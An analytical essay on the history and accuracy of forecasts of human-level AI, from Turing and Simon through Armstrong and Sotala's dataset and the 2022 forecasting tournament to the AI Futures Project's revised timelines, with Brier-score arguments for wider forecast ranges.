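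People had phrased their predictions in many ways, so Armstrong reduced each to a single "median" year:

- A range became its midpoint, rounded down.
- A year to which someone gave a 50% chance stayed as it was.
- A set of expert opinions became the date of the middle expert.
- A date for slightly subhuman or superhuman AI counted as a date for human-level AI, if the person gave no other.

These rules would turn Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 into 2017, a year he never named. Some phrases also required judgement. "Within thirty years" could be read as a range with a midpoint fifteen years away, or as an end date thirty years away.

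The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was about 26 years, according to *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014). But many predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive.

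Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect this. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive does it once or twice and may wait decades for the answer. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", which people can schedule because it needs only work and money, from "insight", which they can't. Their example of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had been open since the nineteenth century. Nobody could sensibly have predicted when it would be solved.

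### The mislabelled column

The comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, not whether they were an expert. "Expert authority" was one of eight possible answers, and exactly 62 predictions had that label. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on AI researchers could count as an expert. Five people, including Kurzweil and Moravec, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong redid the comparison with four groups. One of these, "AGI researchers", consists of people who worked explicitly on general AI when most of the field did not.

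| Group | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but the people who had committed their careers to general AI expected it much sooner than the rest of the field.

AI Impacts, the research group that Grace worked for, had meanwhile rebuilt the data. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cut the 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results entered as one person's view, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI or that came from a biased search. It also added some predictions that the original had missed. AI Impacts replaced the single median with two dates: the year from which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not, and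 the year until which it implied that AI was less likely than not. This method can also produce odd results, such as recording a date of 3000 for someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000.

The median predicted date hardly changed. It was 2030 by Armstrong's method, both before and after the clean-up, and 2037 and 2033 by the two new measures. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, although these figures are based on only 13 and 16 predictions.

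### Are new predictions like the failed ones?

Armstrong and Sotala thought current predictions probably had the same errors as the failed ones, because both showed the same spread of waiting times. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that this comparison is biased, because predictions of short waits are the first to fail.

Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years respectively. By the end of 2010, all three 10-year predictions have failed, along with two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. The failures lean towards short waits even though people's habits never changed. For all the predictions to show the same mix of waits as the failures, forecasters in 2010 would have to predict much shorter waits than their predecessors, with perhaps six saying 10 years, three saying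 20 and none saying 30. So if failed predictions do look like all predictions, people's habits have probably changed. But there are only 15 actual failures, so the resemblance could easily be chance.

AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 had similar waiting times. The exception was the six predictions made before 1980, which all had waiting times shorter than the overall median of 30 years. This would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

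An honest forecaster can keep predicting that human-level AI is about 20 years away, although a cynic would say that forecasters choose this distance because it makes their work seem important and can't be proved wrong before they retire. Someone who believes that AI has a constant 3% chance of arriving each year will put the median 23 years away, and if it hasn't arrived ten years later, will put it 23 years away again. AI Impacts notes that some reasonable beliefs about AI's arrival look the same however much time has passed. Still, the pattern suggests that forecasters learned little from decades of research, since new information ought to have moved their estimates one way or the other.

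### How optimistic the pioneers were

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, read histories of AI and looked up the original wording of famous predictions (Muehlhauser 2016). He found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it.

The most extreme example comes from a 1970 article in Life magazine, which quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the moon unaided. Minsky later said that he had agreed with a colleague's estimate of four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing it dates from 1981, so he may have misremembered his earlier forecast.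 In 1967, Minsky himself had written that he was convinced that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

Muehlhauser also defends Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as handling rough terrain or serving customers in person. But comparative advantage depends on relative costs, so people can keep some jobs even if machines can do all of them. The context shows that Simon wasn't predicting the end of human work, but he was still wrong about what machines could do by 1980.

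The most outspoken pioneers were also unrepresentative. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. Of these, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. When Grace (2015) reviewed the survey in *Michie and overoptimism*, only about a quarter of the answers had proved wrong. The 50 years ended in 2022 without human-level AI, so the 42% who expected it to take longer were right.

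The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that captured a specialist's decisions in one narrow job, though people often cite it as another broken promise. Muehlhauser found only three dates for human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and Moravec and Waltz projected all three from computing power.

Muehlhauser disagrees with AI Impacts mainly about how much can be concluded from the numbers. He found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, the futurists who gathered on mailing lists such as the Extropians' in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The people who collected the data belonged to the same circles. A search among machine-learning researchers might have found quite different dates, so he draws no strong conclusion from any pattern in the collection. His caution seems right,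 and it applies equally to AI Impacts' reassuring comparison of old and new predictions and to Armstrong and Sotala's gloomy one.

It would have been hard at the time to know whom to trust. In 1955 the organisers of a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, including Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought ten people could make significant progress in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong and colleagues consider them the best experts available and their plan sensible, but they were badly wrong. Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, correctly predicted that the optimism would fade, and mostly for the right reasons. But he overreached in the other direction by suggesting that digital computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and that nobody could do anything directly towards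 making them intelligent.

### Do people predict AI in time to save themselves?

Kelly charted the Singularity in 2007 to test an observation by Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT. She had collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds. Nobody kept the data, but she had found that each date fell at about the time the predictor would turn seventy.

Armstrong and Sotala tested whether people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They used 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, 17% would have fallen that close.

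AI Impacts correlated each forecaster's age with the number of years they expected to wait. If everyone predicted AI for their own eightieth birthday, a 30-year-old would say 50 years, a 60-year-old would say 20, and the correlation would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero. The sample is small enough that a true correlation of −0.2 could easily produce that result, so a slight tendency for older forecasters to expect shorter waits is still possible, but a strong one is not.

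Maes may still have been right about uploading. AI Impacts points out that a person who fears death has an obvious reason to hope for uploading by a certain date, but that human-level AI wouldn't necessarily save anyone. The test also can't detect other wishful thinking, such as enthusiasts of any age expecting AI too soon.

### Famous forecasts in their original words

Many well-known forecasts are more careful than the versions people repeat. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He believed that in about fifty years a computer would fool an average interrogator at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. He specified a memory of about a billion binary digits, which home computers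 had by 2000, but no program then came close to his standard. Language models have since met it, more than twenty years later than he predicted.

Simon gave his boldest forecasts in a November 1957 lecture written with his colleague Allen Newell. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, they also thought that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. Simon and Newell further predicted that in a "visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. In 2020, Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* judged that the world was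 still some distance from that future. The distance is much smaller now, and the prediction can't be called late because it had no deadline.

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking, wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century, meaning one that far surpassed every intellectual activity of any human. If he meant 51%, his Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. If he meant 90%, it is 0.81. His other forecasts, which Muehlhauser collected, are easier to interpret. In 1959 Good expected a useful artificial brain in 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed that an explosion of machine-made science would come in 1978, and in 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take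 ten years. The predicted dates were 20, 16 and 24 years away, which fits the pattern that Armstrong and Sotala found across the field.

| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: a machine fools 30% of interrogators | About 2000 | More than 20 years late |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is chess champion | 1967 | 30 years late |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: critics accept a computer's music | 1967 | Too vague to score |
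| Simon and Newell, 1957: most psychological theories are about programs | 1967 | Wrong |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can | 1980 | Wrong |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not | End of 2000 | Did not happen |
| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved | The 1990s, if a generation is about 30 years | Wrong |

All the forecasts were too early, but by different amounts. Chess took four times as long as Simon and Newell expected. Turing's fifty-year forecast took a little over seventy years to come true, which is fairly good for a forecast made when the few computers in existence filled whole rooms.

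### Kurzweil's marks for 2009

Kurzweil is a more useful case because he made enough predictions to calculate a meaningful success rate. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009 in detail. He later counted 108 predictions in the book and marked 89 as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. That adds up to 94%, as IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reported in 2010. His score in a later count was 127 out of 147, or 86%.

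Armstrong and colleagues asked nine volunteers to mark the same book. They split it into 172 statements and gave each volunteer the list in random order. Anything that had come true by 2011 counted as true. The volunteers made 531 assessments:

| Verdict | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Could not classify | 11% |

That is 42% at least weakly true, or 48% excluding the unclassifiable answers. The programmer Dan Luu, who graded several futurists by his own standards, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

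The range from 7% to 94% reflects differences in marking more than Kurzweil's accuracy. Some of the gap comes from how markers divide the text into separate predictions. For example, Kurzweil correctly predicted that people in 2009 would mostly use portable computers, but wrongly predicted that these would commonly be embedded in rings, earrings and clothing. The rest comes from words that can be read strictly or loosely. In 2010 he stood by his prediction that chips with stacked layers would be common, though a market survey had forecast that they would have only about 6% of the semiconductor market outside memory even by 2015. He defended his prediction of eyeglasses that project images into the eye by saying that some existed and that he had never claimed they would be common.

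The volunteers' score also needs a baseline. IEEE Spectrum argues that Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal. He won praise for predicting in 1990 that people would use networked computers for everyday business, but by 1987 the French were already doing so on almost three million terminals. Armstrong and colleagues were more impressed, because many of the predictions for 2009 were specific enough to be proved wrong. They thought his results supported his method of projecting trends in computing, but that he scored himself too generously to be a good judge of his own record. He gave himself 94%, which left him little reason to change his approach.

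### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Forecasts of technology in general help show whether AI is unusual. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). Forecasts with an average rating of 2 or better counted as accurate, and about 45% met that standard, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. The best forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business, and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst were human hibernation, excavation with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence. The futurist Andy Hines also marked the list and judged 49% of the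 forecasts accurate.

Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their main list of a hundred innovations. For a separate list of "less likely" innovations, they suggested even odds, give or take a factor of five, which allows probabilities up to 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they must have given the innovations on the main list higher probabilities than that. If they gave each one 90%, their Brier score is 0.45.

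About 80% of the computing and communication forecasts were accurate, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. Assigning each of them 90% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.17. Albright attributes their accuracy to a steady fall in the cost of computing and communication, which forecasters could already see in 1967. Cheaper components made experiments cheaper, which let more people contribute and kept costs falling. No such trend existed for hibernation. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, similarly observes that someone who had extended the trends of 1966 would have expected too much progress in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living, and too little only in electronics.

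Human-level AI also depends on computing, yet the early dates for it were wrong. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between grind, which is progress through steady work, and insight, which requires new ideas. That distinction probably explains why forecasts of computer use did better. Businesses could find uses for computers as soon as they could afford them, so predicting that computers would become cheap was nearly enough to predict their spread. Human-level AI also required insight, because nobody in 1967 knew how to make a computer understand a sentence.

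Other studies suggest that predicting whether something will happen and predicting when it will happen call for different methods. Fye (2013) found that forecasts based on expert opinion were the most likely to name events that did happen, while quantitative methods were best at getting the date right. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so the run of premature dates for AI isn't typical of technology forecasts. But expertise may not help much with either question. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of American predictions from those years had come true or were coming true, and that specialists had done no better in their own fields than non-specialists.

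### What the record leaves out

Most early papers on AI did not discuss when it would match humans. Muehlhauser suspects that, as with Kelly's chart, people who expected a long wait had less reason to say so. Later data provide some evidence of this, since surveys give dates about ten years later than public statements by similar people. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* adds that people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, so even a perfect survey of the field would be biased toward early dates.

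A more basic problem is that the record could not have contained a success, however good the forecasters were, because nobody had built human-level AI. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala's database held 15 predictions that had failed and 80 whose dates had not yet come. The absence of human-level AI refuted all 15, so they are not 15 separate pieces of evidence. They show that some people were too optimistic, but not that the people who named later dates were wrong too.

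Opinion about a predicted date can change a lot before the date arrives. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass for human by 2029. In 2010, IEEE Spectrum reported that neuroscientists and AI researchers considered his timetable highly unrealistic, but few would say so as readily now. The median date in Armstrong and Sotala's collection was 2030, which was 18 years away when they published and well inside the range that had made them suspicious. If Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the 2030 date was only about three years too late.

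## How forecasts of AI made since 2020 compare with what happened

Most people who have forecast AI progress since 2020 expected too little. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of events. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd thinks anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

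Todd also graded his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate. He was more bullish than most of the panel. The table compares some of his and other people's forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% solved (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
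| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | 23% solved (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had not expected AI to solve 97% of FrontierMath until 2030, so progress on it ran more than three years ahead of him.

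He attributes his errors mainly to two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Suppose a score has gone from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects two more points every six months will predict 12% two years later, but if the score keeps doubling, it will reach 64%.

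The largest errors concerned mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems, with a computer-checked proof, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given a Millennium-type result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.86. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such a result, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

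Armstrong and Sotala had used a famous open problem in mathematics as their example of insight, and they were right that nobody could say when the breakthrough would come. It came 28 years sooner than the typical researcher expected, even though many people treat the need for insight as a reason to expect a long wait.

Todd's examples are less independent than they look, because most of them reflect the same fact, that AI progress sped up in 2024 and has stayed faster since. Forecasters also did better on the wider economy. Most of them correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

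Some recent forecasts have continued to set dates that were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among the five predictions it has settled. Three of the misses were company leaders' predictions for 2025. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human, Amodei that it would write 90% of code, and Altman that AI agents would join the workforce. The site tracks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be extreme, so its 20% success rate can't be compared with Todd's results.

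### The 2022 tournament

A more systematic test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. It rewarded its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

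Four of the questions were about what AI could do. Three asked about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

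| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

According to Gizmodo, the experts had expected the gold medal in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035. It came three years after the tournament, rather than eight or thirteen.

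These results favour the experts, but how strongly is unclear. If the four questions were independent, the outcomes would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how fast AI systems were improving, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The outcome of a typical question, taken alone, is only about three times as likely under the experts' probabilities.

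Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. One reason may be that the experts overestimated progress in climate technology by more than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts had also expected faster progress in AI, where this made their forecasts more accurate. Their better results on AI may therefore be partly due to enthusiasm for their own subject.

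Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change, and extending the current trend. These methods were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the medians didn't beat extending the trend either.

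AI researchers made similar errors outside the tournament. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, researchers surveyed in 2022 thought AI wouldn't be able to write simple Python programs until about 2027. In a survey a year later, their estimate was 2025, although AI could arguably do it already. Between the two surveys, their median date for "high-level machine intelligence" moved 13 years earlier.

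### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

Kokotajlo became known for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 forecast that described the next five years of AI year by year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, most of it could pass for a "basically reasonable history". He later founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the years by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving. They now use AGI to mean TED-AI, the top-expert-dominating AI defined earlier. The last row of the table applies the change of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) described in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

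| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In the nine months after *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo moved his date later by about two and a half years and Lifland moved his by about three and a half. Several newspapers made the change look bigger by comparing the scenario's most likely year with later medians.

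The table leaves out two of Lifland's revisions, to 2035 and 2032 during 2024. With those included, he moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. Forecasters who have taken all the evidence into account shouldn't be able to guess which way they will move next. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction only one time in 16, so he had probably been reacting too slowly to new evidence. Since then he has moved in both directions.

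The group's comparison of events with its scenario reversed in a similar way. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that, at 65% of the predicted pace, the progression from full coding automation to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than taking place during 2027. A critic quoted at Second Thoughts objected that even 65% was too generous, because it mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI's speed-up of research and development was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The reply was that AI companies' revenue had since passed the scenario's figure. Todd notes that by September Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion the scenario had given the largest company. By November the group had concluded that AI's contribution to the pace of progress, which had looked like the scenario's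 weakest point, was ahead of schedule.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecast dates for an "Automated Coder" earlier because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. They define an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Their forecasts had relied on the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because a new Claude model had impressed him. This change was a judgement about the threshold, like the old guesses about the computing power of the brain.

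By August they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, subtracted 1 from the speed-up to get the benefit from AI, and assumed that this benefit doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that:

- programmers with AI worked at twice their normal speed, a benefit of 1;
- the benefit doubled every five months;
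- an Automated Coder would mean working at 20 times normal speed, a benefit of 19.

Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. But the employees were estimating their own speed-up, and Kokotajlo gave some weight to colleagues who thought the benefit was growing more slowly.

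The forecasters on this small team had much the same evidence but gave very different ranges. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's 80% range was June 2027 to October 2070.

Lifland and colleagues revised their dates again less than three months later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. They took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues all now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 between 35% and 65%.

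They checked the new date with several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their own model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods depend on data from Anthropic. METR also wouldn't have been surprised if the true acceleration was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If it was 1.3, AI would account for a factor of only about 1.2, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

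Others also moved their dates earlier that month. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, a forecasting group, had changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. That shortens the expected wait from about five years to about two.

### Barring a slowdown

The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it is a forecast and not an inevitability claim. Suppose someone puts the chance of arrival in 2027 at 65% without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that year out. Their overall probability is 0.75 × 0.65, or 49%, so they can consistently call arrival in 2027 likely without a slowdown and slightly unlikely overall.

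In August, Lifland and colleagues specified that their forecasts assumed development would go "as fast as is technically feasible". They admitted that they hadn't thought much about the question before, and that some of them had been making different assumptions. Some of the changes in their earlier dates may therefore reflect different ideas about whether anyone would deliberately slow development.

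A conditional forecast is also harder to score. If governments halt AI research in 2027, the forecast will be void rather than wrong. People could disagree about whether a smaller slowdown was substantial enough to void it. On 1 December, AI Forecast Ledger's news round-up *The Wire* (2026) listed reports that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model over concerns about safety and self-improvement, and that OpenAI had called for a slower pace without giving details. If the superhuman researcher arrives in early 2028 after several delays of this kind, the forecasters and their critics could disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or its condition was not met.

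Forecasters may also be worse at predicting a slowdown than at predicting what AI will be able to do. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and found that the technical predictions were accurate, while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly were not. Kokotajlo foresaw that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, and roughly how much computing the largest training run of 2024 would use. Extending a trend works well for such quantities, but there is no comparable trend for whether a government will intervene. A good technical record is therefore a reason to trust a forecast of what AI will be able to do if development isn't slowed more than a guess about whether it will be slowed.

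### What errors in both directions imply

Forecasters still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares two forecasts. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted AGI in 2027, while the panel Todd had joined gave a median date of 2050 in June. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. Benaich's report did not define it. Different meanings of AGI may explain part of the 23-year gap, but probably not all of it.

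Before 2020, most dated forecasts of human-level AI that had come due were too early. Since then, most forecasts of specific abilities have been too late. These errors don't cancel out, because the forecasts were about different things. Someone can underestimate AI's mathematics scores for next year and still expect AI to do every job sooner than it will. A forecaster can't use either record to work out how many years to add to or subtract from a date.

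Lifland tried a correction of this sort in 2021, when his median was 2060. He discounted near dates because he thought people drawn to AI were biased towards them. He may well have been right about the bias, since the people who announce dates tend to be those who expect early ones. But the bias was little evidence of how fast AI was improving, and a year later he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on the MATH and MMLU tests.

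A better response to errors in both directions is to widen the range. Suppose a forecaster's median for some event is the end of 2032, and they give probabilities for three deadlines:

| Forecast | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2032 | By the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Wider on both sides | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Stretched later only | 5% | 20% | 50% |

The last forecast is what someone might give who had concluded from the failures of the 1960s that near dates are usually wrong.

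If the event happens in 2027, it meets all three deadlines. The narrow forecast then scores (0.05 − 1)², (0.5 − 1)² and (0.95 − 1)², an average of 0.385. The same calculation gives the other average Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Forecast | Event in 2027 | Event in 2032 | No event by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.385 | 0.085 | 0.385 |
| Wider on both sides | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
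| Stretched later only | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Widening the range on both sides improves the score by 0.075 if the event comes early or late, and worsens it by 0.025 if the event comes close to the expected date. Extending the range only towards later years gives the best score if the event comes late, but by far the worst if it comes early or on time.

Widening the range is therefore worthwhile if there is more than a 25% chance that the event will happen outside 2029 to 2036. The narrow forecaster puts that chance at 10%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave less than a 10% chance to three of the four AI outcomes that then occurred. Those outcomes were connected, so this may have been one surprise rather than three, but it is a reason to doubt anyone who is 90% sure that AI will reach a milestone within a particular eight-year period.
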